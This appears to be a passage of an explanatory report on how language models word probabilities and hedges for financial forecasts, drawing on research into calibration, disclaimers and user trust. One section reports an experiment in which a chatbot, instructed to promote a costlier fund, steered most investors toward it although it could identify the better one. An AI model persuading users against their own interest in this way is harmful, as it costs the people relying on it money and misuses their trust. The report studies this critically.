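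Petridis and colleagues also measured how much information a model loses by putting a number into words. They gave each model a number, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase meant. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, which did best, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 15 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models did worse than they would have by answering 50 every time. A 70% chance of success is only 3.3 points from Larkfield's break-even point, so even if the best of these models both chose and interpreted the word, it would be too imprecise to show whether the trade was worth making.

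## How confidence, hedges and disclaimers change decisions

Once readers have decided what probability "likely" means, they still have to decide whether to act on it, which depends partly on how much they trust the forecaster. A developer might fear that users will ignore a chatbot that admits uncertainty and switch to a rival that sounds sure. For more than twenty years, psychologists have studied how admitting uncertainty affects trust, and two of their best-known results seem to conflict.

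### The appeal of a confident adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chance that each of several fictional shares would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. According to an early account of the research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), there were 24 shares, and two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

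Both advisers predicted the same number of shares correctly, yet the students thought the overconfident adviser knew more. In the third experiment, they also thought that adviser had made more correct predictions. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy.

The shortcut can be expensive. Suppose one adviser gives Larkfield a 60% chance of meeting its guidance and another gives it 85%. The break-even point in the earlier example is above 60%, so if 60% is the sounder estimate, a user who trusts the bolder adviser makes a bad trade. If Larkfield then meets its guidance, both advisers look right, which hides the mistake.

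### An unsure adviser and an uncertain event

An adviser can express doubt about their own knowledge ("I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win") or describe the uncertainty of the game itself ("The Cubs have a 57% chance"). Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested these separately in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the first six, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. Before each prediction, they read advice that varied in wording but was always good, because the researchers took it from well-calibrated betting markets.

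The blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) quotes the results for each wording:

| Wording of the advice | Rating compared with a flat "will win" |
|---|---|
| An exact or approximate chance ("about a 57% chance") | Better |
| A percentage of confidence ("I am 57% confident that") | The same |
| "Will probably win" | Worse |
| "I am not sure, but" before the prediction | Worse |

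Participants were no less likely to follow the uncertain advice than the flat predictions. In the last two studies, they chose between two advisers. When the first gave a flat prediction and the second an approximate percentage, 82% chose the second, compared with 16% when the second gave the flat prediction.

The poor rating for "probably" is a problem for chatbots, which use such words freely. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes "probably" as the one exception among the ways of expressing uncertainty about the game. "More likely to win" was not rated as poorly, so using a word instead of a number doesn't fully explain the result.

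Most of this evidence consists of ratings, and people may rate an adviser highly without following the advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*, therefore measured what people did when a forecast came with a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the result. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made their own predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw a forecast that usually came from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in an American football game. Others also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most studies, participants then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their bonus.

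In all but one study, people followed the forecast more often when it came with a range, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. The effect didn't depend on how wide the range was, whether participants knew the forecaster's record, or how good the advice was. Because a range can make even a poor forecast more persuasive, persuasiveness isn't a reliable sign of good phrasing.

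### How both results can be true

In Price and Stone's study, both advisers gave probabilities, and students preferred the one whose probabilities were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons mostly compared a probability with a prediction stated as certain. The two sets of findings are compatible, since someone can prefer "a 60% chance" to "will" and still prefer 85% to 60%. Gaertig and Simmons also found that people's preference for uncertain advice over certain advice was stronger when the stated probability was higher, which supports this reading.

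Feedback on accuracy also affects how much people trust confident advisers. In their later article, Gaertig and Simmons note that people tend to prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they can't easily check how accurate the advisers have been. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), reports that confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility once events prove them wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge holds up better. A chatbot user gets little of this feedback, because Larkfield publishes its results months after the conversation and few people keep a record of a chatbot's forecasts.

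The subject of the forecast may also matter. Rude (2023) suggests that the two sets of findings may differ because people perceived different kinds of uncertainty. Sports fans know that luck decides many games, so a flat prediction may sound naive to them, but they might expect an expert on Larkfield to know the answer.

Readers also differ in how they respond to confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied between forecasts. The finding about reflective thinkers seems to conflict with Price and Stone's third experiment, which suggested that people who enjoy thinking hard were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. The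 studies may have measured different traits, but a developer shouldn't assume that thoughtful users will recognize false confidence.

On this evidence, a chatbot that gives Larkfield a 70% chance of success is unlikely to lose many users to one that writes that Larkfield "will" succeed, but it may well lose users to one that gives a 90% chance.

### Narrow ranges and vague managers

Company managers can forecast earnings as a single figure or a range. Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, examined 11 years of earnings forecasts and found that companies with more uncertain earnings were more likely to choose a range. They also ran three experiments on how investors react, in which slightly imprecise forecasts were the most popular and wider ranges were less appealing.

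Du and colleagues explain this as a two-stage decision. Investors first judge whether a single figure or a range suits the subject, then look for the most precise range that seems reasonable. For Larkfield's revenue, they might prefer $490–510 million to a single figure of $500 million, but find $400–600 million useless. Du and colleagues conclude that investors want as much precision as the information justifies. But investors often can't tell how much precision is justified, so a forecaster can please them with a range that is too narrow.

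A single figure isn't a reliable sign of confidence. *The Superficial Precision of Point Forecasts* (2023) reports that companies often give single-figure forecasts whether analysts agree or disagree widely about their earnings. Sophisticated investors who saw both a single figure and a range in a hypothetical announcement overwhelmingly found the range more informative and more credible.

People respond less well to vague words than to ranges. Dzielinski, Wagner and Zeckhauser, in *Straight Talkers and Vague Talkers*, studied companies' earnings calls. Analysts and the stock market responded less, and more slowly, to earnings news from managers who routinely used words such as "approximately", "probably" and "maybe". The study was observational, and vague managers may run companies that are harder to understand. Still, the pattern is consistent with the poor rating sports fans gave "probably",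 and it comes from people trading with real money.

### Credibility after the result

A forecaster also has to keep people's trust after they learn the outcome. In two experiments with 258 and 601 participants, Collins and Mandel told people what happened to the fictional Bayosia shares after the adviser's forecast. Participants imagined that they had followed the forecast, buying after a high probability and staying out after a low one. They then rated the forecast's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and their trust in the adviser. Collins and Mandel combined these ratings into a credibility score.

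Giving a number instead of a word made the adviser more credible only when the forecast was low and the share then rose. In the larger experiment, an adviser who had said "about a 25% chance" kept more credibility than one who had said "unlikely", by 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores typically vary around their average). If the share fell instead, the adviser who had said "unlikely" was more credible, by about half a standard deviation. For high forecasts, advisers who said "likely" and "about a 75% chance" were equally credible whether the share rose or fell.

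Collins and Mandel argue that people hear "unlikely" as advice not to buy, so they blame the forecaster more if the share rises and give the forecaster more credit if it falls. Once the researchers accounted for how well the implied advice had turned out, the forecast's numerical error explained almost none of the remaining differences in credibility.

The Larkfield forecast is high, so replacing "likely" with "70%" probably wouldn't protect the chatbot's reputation after a miss. In the larger experiment, the average credibility score was 5.5 when the share moved as the adviser had expected and 2.6 when it didn't. Even a well-calibrated model's 70% forecasts sometimes fail, so a developer who judged a model by users' ratings after each result would mark down sound forecasts that failed by chance.

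### Disclaimers before and after a loss

Unlike a hedge, a disclaimer leaves the forecast itself unchanged, and researchers have tested whether such notices affect investors at all.

American mutual funds often advertise high past returns, although these predict little about future returns. The SEC requires the advertisements to warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. *Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010) tested this warning on students. *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising* (Palmiter and Taha, 2012) states that the warning fails to reduce investors' focus on past returns.

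The 2010 experiment also included a stronger warning that funds that had beaten their peers "generally do not outperform them in the future". According to FA Magazine (2010), this worked better, but past returns kept some of their appeal. The researchers conceded that their results probably overstated the effect of warnings, because the students read the advertisements more carefully than someone flipping through a magazine would.

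The standard warning is true of every fund, even an excellent one, so it gives readers no reason to lower their estimate for a particular fund. The stronger version includes a fact about how often success continues. Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) reached a similar conclusion from seven experiments in *Fooled by Success*. Their participants understood the SEC's disclosure but still expected winning funds to keep winning, an error known as the "hot hand" bias. Their remedy, reported in USC Marshall's *Needed*, is to tell investors that past performance is irrelevant.

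The earlier argument for borrowing the courts' standards depended on an untested assumption that specific warnings help readers more than boilerplate. The fund experiments offer some support for that assumption. For Larkfield, the equivalent of the stronger warning would be a fact that should change the user's estimate, such as how often companies that need an unusually strong final quarter achieve one.

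Taha asked why regulators should permit performance figures if a good disclosure makes people disregard them. He and Palmiter later urged the SEC to consider reinstating a ban on performance advertising. The same argument applies to chatbots. A model with no sound basis for a forecast should leave it out rather than include it with a notice to ignore it.

In *Disclaiming the Future*, Asay and Hales (2018) tested how disclaimers on company forecasts affect nonprofessional investors. In their first experiment, only some participants saw a notice about the company's forward-looking statements. According to Governance Intelligence, those who saw it were less enthusiastic about the company's prospects, but both groups put almost the same value on the company.

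In the second experiment, people who had already suffered an investment loss felt less wronged and less entitled to compensation if they had seen a disclaimer (CPA Practice Advisor, 2018). But with or without a disclaimer, investors felt more wronged if the evidence suggested that managers had knowingly published a false forecast. Asay and Hales think their results support judges who have narrowed the safe harbour.

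The disclaimer "This is not financial advice" is shorter and even less informative than a company's cautionary paragraph, so it is unlikely to affect a user's decision more. It might still reduce complaints, and a developer who counted them could conclude that the disclaimer was working even though users were losing as much money as before.

### Hedges in a chatbot's answers

In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI expresses uncertainty. They asked 404 people medical questions and gave some participants help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies contained a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. They seem to have improved because they rejected more of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects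 that were not statistically significant.

Gaertig and Simmons's participants disliked advisers who said they were not sure, but Kim and colleagues' experiment shows why a developer shouldn't simply remove "I'm not sure" from a model's answers. Hedging weak answers is useful because users trust them less and look elsewhere, but if the model hedges every answer, users lose trust in the good ones too.

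The length of an answer also affects trust. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the models were on multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer), people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that writes six paragraphs on the pump industry before giving Larkfield a 70% chance may therefore leave the user more confident than one that gives the same figure in two sentences.

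In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o and two Llama models, all now outdated, to answer exam questions with an expression of confidence in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. When GPT-4o used a strong expression, it was wrong about 15% of the time overall (11% in English and 18% in Mandarin). The larger Llama model was wrong in 39% of such answers and the smaller in 49%.

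They then gave bilingual speakers difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, and showed them only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. Because they never saw the model's answer, their choices depended largely on the phrase. In every language, people relied on confident phrases often enough to risk accepting many wrong answers.

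GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak. But the same bilingual speakers were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its English translation, so the extra hedging did not make the Japanese replies safer. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so readers may take each hedge less seriously. If that explanation is right, users of a chatbot that hedges everything could learn to ignore hedges in any language.

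Rathi and colleagues also point out that people rely on a plain answer, with no expression of confidence, even more than on one that sounds certain. Leaving out the hedge therefore affects how much people rely on a prediction. "Larkfield will meet its guidance" may persuade more people than "I am certain that Larkfield will meet its guidance".

### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Investors don't seem to distrust AI advice on principle. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) gave 1,176 participants in three paid experiments investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) report in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* that participants were more likely to follow ChatGPT's recommendations. They then tested what happens when a chatbot's advice is bad.

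Their experiment had 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 played investors and the rest played advisers or banks. Each investor decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One charged an order fee of 2 units on each purchase and a management fee of 9% at the end. The other charged 6 units and 3%. For each contribution:

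final value = (contribution − order fee) × (1 − management fee) × market growth

Market growth is the same for both funds, so which one is better depends only on how much the investor contributes. An investor who contributes 45 units keeps 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 units before growth in the first fund and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 in the second. An investor who contributes 100 units keeps 89.2 in the first and 91.2 in the second. The second fund becomes better at about 67 units.

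Some investors chose alone. Others exchanged up to ten messages with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini, or with another participant who acted as an adviser. The researchers told each chatbot at random to promote one of the funds, but didn't supply any arguments. The table gives the share of investors who chose the better fund:

| Source of advice | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
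|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated sponsor | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund, so the chatbot that promoted the worse one nearly halved the share of correct choices. When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99% of cases, so its advice did not result from a mistake about the fees. Human advisers who worked in finance influenced choices more than other people did, but less than the chatbot.

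Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but this made almost no difference, with 35.2% choosing correctly instead of 34.4%. The estimate is imprecise and compatible with a benefit of up to about nine percentage points. Investors also did not learn which fund would earn the bank its bonus. A more specific disclosure, such as "The bank earns more if you choose this fund", might have worked better. However, Greubel and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Salvi and colleagues, in which explicit labels for sponsored products did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence.

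In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg argues that providers should be required to keep AI advice in line with customers' interests and to have it monitored and audited. The experiment supports the concern behind this proposal, though it did not test audits. It also shows a limit of careful phrasing, because research on hedges generally assumes that the model is offering its best estimate. Users could have checked the fund chatbot's advice with a few lines of arithmetic, but most of those it steered towards the worse fund still chose that fund. Nobody can check a forecast of Larkfield's revenue that way until the results come out.

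### Real money, small bonuses and quizzes

Only the study of managers' calls and Baldinger's trading data from Mezzi cover people with substantial money at stake, and neither isolates the effect of a hedge.

Merkle, Greubel and colleagues, and Gaertig and Simmons paid participants according to their choices, but the sums were small. In Gaertig and Simmons's sports studies from 2023, the largest bonuses ranged from $0.90 to $3.50. In the fund experiment, participants earned £4.46 on average, including a fixed fee of £2.50. The payment formula implies that choosing the wrong fund cost an investor who contributed 45 units about 4 pence on average, and one who contributed 100 units about 6 pence. Some participants may have followed the chatbot because checking its advice wasn't worth the effort. People would presumably take more care with their savings, though how much more is unknown.

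The experiments on overconfident advisers, Bayosia, fund advertisements and company disclaimers used investment scenarios with no savings at risk. The evidence on how people react to a language model's own hedges is even less like investing, because it comes from medical questions, exam-style questions and geography trivia. A doubtful user can look up the answers to those questions. A user who doubts a chatbot's forecast for Larkfield can only look for more evidence, because the outcome is not yet known. None of these experiments randomly assigned investors to see "likely", "70%" or a disclaimer and then recorded what they did with their own savings.

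## What it means for a hedge to match a model's uncertainty

People rely less on an answer that opens with "I'm not sure", so a hedge helps them only if the model uses it on answers that are more likely to be wrong. Researchers check this by comparing the model's words with its internal confidence, with how often its claims are true, or with what readers conclude. A model can do well on any one of these comparisons and badly on the other two.

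### Faithful hedging, calibration and reader calibration

- **Faithful hedging.** The words convey the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model itself assigns to the claim. If the model assigns 90% to "Larkfield will meet its guidance", a faithful reply conveys 90%, even if 90% is far too high.
- **Calibration.** The chances that the words convey match how often the claims come true, as defined earlier.
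- **Reader calibration.** The probabilities that readers form from the text match the frequency of truth. Of all the claims to which readers give a 70% chance, about 70% come true.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) traces the idea behind reader calibration to a 2024 paper by Band and colleagues, who judged a statement of confidence by whether it lets users make calibrated predictions.

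Let c be the model's internal confidence in a claim, w the confidence its wording conveys, and r the probability a reader assigns to it after reading. P(true | w = p) is the share of claims worded with confidence p that come true.

faithful hedging: w = c for each claim

calibration: P(true | w = p) = p for every p

reader calibration: P(true | r = p) = p for every p

Suppose a model answers the guidance question for 100 companies in Larkfield's position. Internally, it assigns each a 90% chance of meeting its guidance, but only 60 do. The table gives three invented cases, and only one relation holds in each.

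| What holds | Internal confidence | Chance the reply states | Chance readers infer | Companies that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful hedging only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Calibration only | 90% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Reader calibration only | 90% | 75% | 60% | 60% |

With faithful hedging only, the replies convey the model's full overconfidence to readers. With calibration only, the developer has corrected the stated figure, but each reply surrounds it with six paragraphs of upbeat analysis, so readers think success is more probable than stated. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations have this effect. With reader calibration only, the stated figure is too high, but regular users have learned to subtract 15 points from the chatbot's figures.

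If each share gains 10% or loses 20%, as in the earlier example, readers who infer a 90% or 80% chance of a gain will buy. They expect to make 7% or 4% per trade, but on average they lose 2%. Readers who infer 60% stay out. Their estimate is right only because the stated figure is too high and they discount it. If the developer corrected the figure to 60%, the same readers would take it to mean 45%.

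All three relations hold if the model's internal confidence is calibrated, its words convey that confidence, and readers take the words as meant. A developer can test each separately to find what needs fixing.

To score faithful hedging, researchers need a number for what the words convey, and they usually take it from average human readings. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, describe the usual score for a sentence:

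faithfulness = 1 − |confidence conveyed − internal confidence|

The invented replies that state 60% would score 0.7, and those that state 75% would score 0.85. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats a hedge's meaning as a spread of values instead of a single number, because an average hides the disagreement among readers.

### Estimating internal confidence from token probabilities

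A model's reply doesn't display its internal confidence, so researchers have to estimate it. One way is to look at how the model produces text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure then picks one. The user sees the chosen token but not the probabilities.

In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) use the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers, which they call inner probabilities. These are easiest to interpret when the prompt allows only two answers. Suppose the prompt tells the model to write A if Larkfield will meet its guidance and B if it will miss. The model gives 63% to A, 27% to B and 10% to all other tokens. If we leave out the other tokens, the probability of A is 63 ÷ (63 + 27) = 70%.

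Longer answers are harder to interpret. A model that completes "The stock market is expected to" might split its probability between "rise" and "increase". Treating these as rival answers would overstate the model's uncertainty. Each token also affects the ones after it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a forecast about an interest-rate cut happens to open with "While", which leads the model to list reservations and then reach a negative conclusion it might otherwise have avoided.

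The same effect makes token probabilities harder to interpret for models that reason at length before answering. By the time such a model writes A or B, its reasoning has usually settled on one of them, so the final token may have a probability near 100% even if a second attempt would have ended with the other letter. Commercial providers also often hide these probabilities or reveal only the highest few.

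### Estimating it by asking again

The other common method uses only the model's text. Liu and Cohan ask the model the same question 20 more times, then use a second language model to check whether each new reply agrees with a sentence in the original reply. Agreement scores 0, contradiction scores 1, and an unclear case scores 0.5.

internal confidence = 1 − (total score ÷ 20)

If 12 of 20 replies agree that Larkfield will meet its guidance, 4 disagree and 4 are unclear, the model's internal confidence is 1 − (4 + 2) ÷ 20 = 0.70, with each unclear reply counted as half a disagreement. A second model compares the replies by meaning, so synonyms don't count as disagreement.

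Chen and colleagues object that resampling takes a lot of computation, is noisy, and gives results that depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. If a model would answer "yes" 70% of the time, an estimate from 20 replies has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Larkfield's break-even probability is only 3.3 points below 70%, so it would take roughly 750 replies to tell the two apart with reasonable assurance. Resampling also tends to miss rare answers. If the model gives an answer 1% of the time, a sample of 20 replies will miss it about four times in five.

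Both methods measure how strongly a model favors an answer, but a model can strongly favor a wrong one. If it learned an incorrect revenue figure from a widely copied article, it may repeat the figure in all 20 replies.

Anyone who applies these methods to forecasts has to separate the stability of the answer from the probability of the event, a problem that quiz questions don't raise. If a model writes "Larkfield has about a 70% chance" every time, resampling gives that sentence an internal confidence of 100%, although the model assigns only 70% to the event. Forcing a yes or no doesn't solve this, because a model that puts the chance at 70% might answer "yes" in 70% of its replies or, since "yes" is more likely to be right, in all of them.

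### GPT-4o's probabilities for financial news

Chen and colleagues ran the only test here of financial predictions. They gave GPT-4o 100,000 news items about individual companies, all published after the model's training data ended in October 2023, and asked whether the share's return would be positive (A) or negative (B). They then compared each answer with how the share price moved between that day's open and close.

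Answers with higher internal probabilities were right more often. GPT-4o was right about 51% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, in the fifth of cases where these probabilities were lowest, and 64.7% of the time in the fifth where they were highest.

The ranking was therefore informative, but the probabilities were far too extreme, clustering near 0% and 100%. When the researchers repeated the task with slightly altered prompts, GPT-4o gave the letter it favoured an average probability of about 98%. If it had hedged faithfully, it would have called most of these predictions almost certain, yet even the most confident fifth were wrong more than a third of the time. As in the invented case, such hedges would have matched the model's probabilities but overstated how often it was right.

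Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, which is closer to what a chatbot's user sees. They then simulated a strategy that bought shares after good overnight news and bet against shares after bad news, with GPT-4o judging which was which:

| News items used | Average yearly return | Return relative to risk (Sharpe ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.6% | 4.24 |
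| High inner confidence | 49.6% | 5.15 |
| High stated confidence | 40.8% | 3.71 |

Filtering by inner confidence improved the results, but filtering by stated confidence did not. The returns are less impressive than they look because the strategy trades every day, which is expensive, and did best among small companies whose shares are hard to trade.

More than 35% of the stated confidence numbers were exactly 0.8. To test whether chance affected the numbers, the researchers took 500 news items on which GPT-4o was nearly undecided and ran each one 100 times. For the same item, the model stated a confidence about 0.03 higher when it picked A than when it picked B. The model writes the letter before the number, so a random pick influences what should be a judgement about the news.

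The result is a reason not to assume that a "70%" in a model's output matches a probability already represented inside the model, although GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026 and a share's movement in one day is a different target from a company's annual revenue.

### Hedges without a fixed meaning

A model might use hedges in its own way and still be useful. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was about 90%, a developer could work this out and translate. Liu and Cohan tested whether models are that consistent. For each hedge, they calculated its marker internal confidence, the average internal confidence of the sentences that contain it:

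marker internal confidence = total internal confidence of sentences with the hedge ÷ number of those sentences

If a model writes "likely" in three sentences with internal confidences of 60%, 80% and 100%, its average confidence for "likely" is 80%. Researchers calculated these averages for 13 models on 11 datasets, mostly of factual and science questions, after instructing the models to hedge precisely. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

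The averages changed a great deal from one dataset to another. These are some of the figures for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model:

| Hedge | Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | Science exam questions (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 58% | 96% |
| "likely" | 57% | 96% |
| "might" | 61% | 86% |
| "possibly" | 50% | 86% |

Internal confidence was much higher for "possibly" in answers about science than for "probably" in answers to hard factual questions. Among the hard questions, it was slightly higher for "might" than for "likely". A developer who inferred the meaning of "likely" from science questions would badly misjudge it on other subjects, and forecasts about companies would be yet another subject. For GPT-5, the average error in predicting a sentence's internal confidence from its hedge was 11 percentage points within a dataset and 26 points between datasets.

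Within a dataset, the averages for different hedges were close together. Their spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across the 13 models and was 0.16 for GPT-5. If a model's hedges averaged 80%, a spread of 0.16 would be a standard deviation of about 13 points. The models' confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0% to 100%, so the hedges conveyed only a small part of that variation.

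Most of the 13 models Liu and Cohan tested appeared to rank their hedges in much the same order from one dataset to the next, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. GPT-5's average rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, dropped from 0.83 to 0.33 when they left out unhedged sentences. Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 0.76 to 0.03, and the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models in all. A reader can learn something from whether these models hedge at all, but much less from whether they choose "likely" or "possibly".

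Larger models used each hedge more consistently across subjects, but they were no better at distinguishing one hedge from another. Liu and Cohan suggest that models use their more confident phrases automatically, whatever their internal confidence. That fits a result in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), where an untrained Llama 3.1 8B's wording systematically failed to match its internal confidence when that confidence was low.

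The 13 models ranged from tiny open ones to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models have since overtaken them all. The researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could. Current models that reason before they answer might do better.

### Putting known probabilities into words

A model could hedge poorly because it is uncertain about the facts or because it has trouble finding the right words. To test only the wording, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models prompts that each contained 100 estimates of an event's probability, presented as another program's output. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

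In the Larkfield example, 100 estimates might centre on 70%. The centre determines the likelihood phrase, and the spread determines the certainty phrase. If the estimates all lie between 67% and 73%, the certainty phrase should express more confidence than if they run from 55% to 85%.

The researchers used six settings, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations. None was about investment, though gambling came closest. They repeated each prompt ten times. Most models usually chose the same phrase each time, and GPT-5.4 always did. But a model can consistently choose a bad phrase, so the researchers also gave each model a "calibration score". It measures how often a stronger phrase goes with a higher number, and it subtracts marks for leaving phrases unused. Despite its name, the score doesn't compare phrases with outcomes, because no events took place.

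GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4's phrases also fitted published definitions well, with an average error of 8 percentage points from the middle of each phrase's range. But it scored only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. The models kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" however widely the estimates varied. Giving them the exact centre and a measure of concentration, so that they had nothing to calculate, didn't raise their scores.

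The certainty scores probably understate how well the models did. Under one version of the penalty for unused phrases, a model that ordered every case correctly but used only two of the seven phrases would score 0.36. The estimates also varied little. By the study's formula, even the least certain sets had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would arguably have been wrong for every set. When the researchers scored the same answers against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

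That is still well below its score for likelihood. Seven of the nine models were small or mid-sized open models, and an eighth was the small commercial GPT-4.1-mini, so the evidence about large commercial models comes from GPT-5.4 alone. On this evidence, a capable model that estimates a 70% chance can find a suitable word for that likelihood but may not find one for how firm the estimate is. A range, such as "between 60% and 80%", avoids the need for such a word.

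### Hedging by default and on request

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared how models worded their answers with whether the answers were correct. They asked a range of models factual questions, using a default prompt that only asked the question and another that also told the model to hedge when uncertain.

To turn models' replies into numbers, researchers collected 50,000 human ratings of hedged sentences and trained a small program to predict the average rating. They then measured the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of 0.47 means the confidence a model conveyed differed from its accuracy by 47 percentage points on average.

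They also measured how well the hedges separated right answers from wrong ones. This figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model can be calibrated without being informative. For example, if 60 of 100 companies meet their guidance, a model that gives each a 60% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

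These are the results for three models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Calibration error, default | Calibration error, told to hedge | Separation, default | Separation, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Claude Sonnet 4 improved greatly when told to hedge, which suggests that it had usable information about its own uncertainty but left it out of its answers by default. GPT-5 barely changed, although Tao and colleagues found that its hedging improved when it reasoned before answering. Few users will think to add "hedge when you are uncertain" to a question about Larkfield, so the developer would have to build in that instruction or train the model to hedge without it.

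A good score in this study doesn't establish reader calibration. To get clean averages, the researchers rejected ratings far from the mean for each level of confidence and kept only 12,762 of the 50,000. Some of the raters had been careless, but others may have understood the words differently, as real users do. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and SimpleQA's questions have settled answers, unlike a question about next quarter's revenue.

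### Guessing instead of declining

A simpler test is whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) has a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience, which it updated in October. The firm's overall index of model ability gives separate weight to answering these questions accurately and to not presenting made-up answers as fact (hallucination).

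Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses at the other 40 and gets them all wrong, while the second declines to answer them. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but only the first gives wrong answers.

A high rank for accuracy is not evidence that a model declines to answer when it should. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but that rank does not show how often it guesses when it lacks the answer. Developers may also gain more from correct answers than from avoiding hallucination, since Artificial Analysis gives accuracy twice as much weight in its overall index.

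A test of this kind reveals little about how a model words a forecast. Nobody knows in October whether Larkfield will meet its guidance. A model that declined every such question would never make up an answer, but it would be no use to the person asking. Declining to answer matters more for the facts behind the forecast. If a model can't find Larkfield's nine-month revenue and makes up a figure, a 70% forecast based on that figure will be worthless, however carefully the model hedges it.

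## Checking financial predictions against outcomes and prices

Most tests of hedging use quiz questions, whose answers the researchers already know. To check forecasts about companies like Larkfield, a developer has to save the model's predictions, wait for the results and score them. If a prediction concerns a share price, the developer also has to compare its accuracy with that of the forecast already implied by the price.

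### Scoring probabilities with the Brier score

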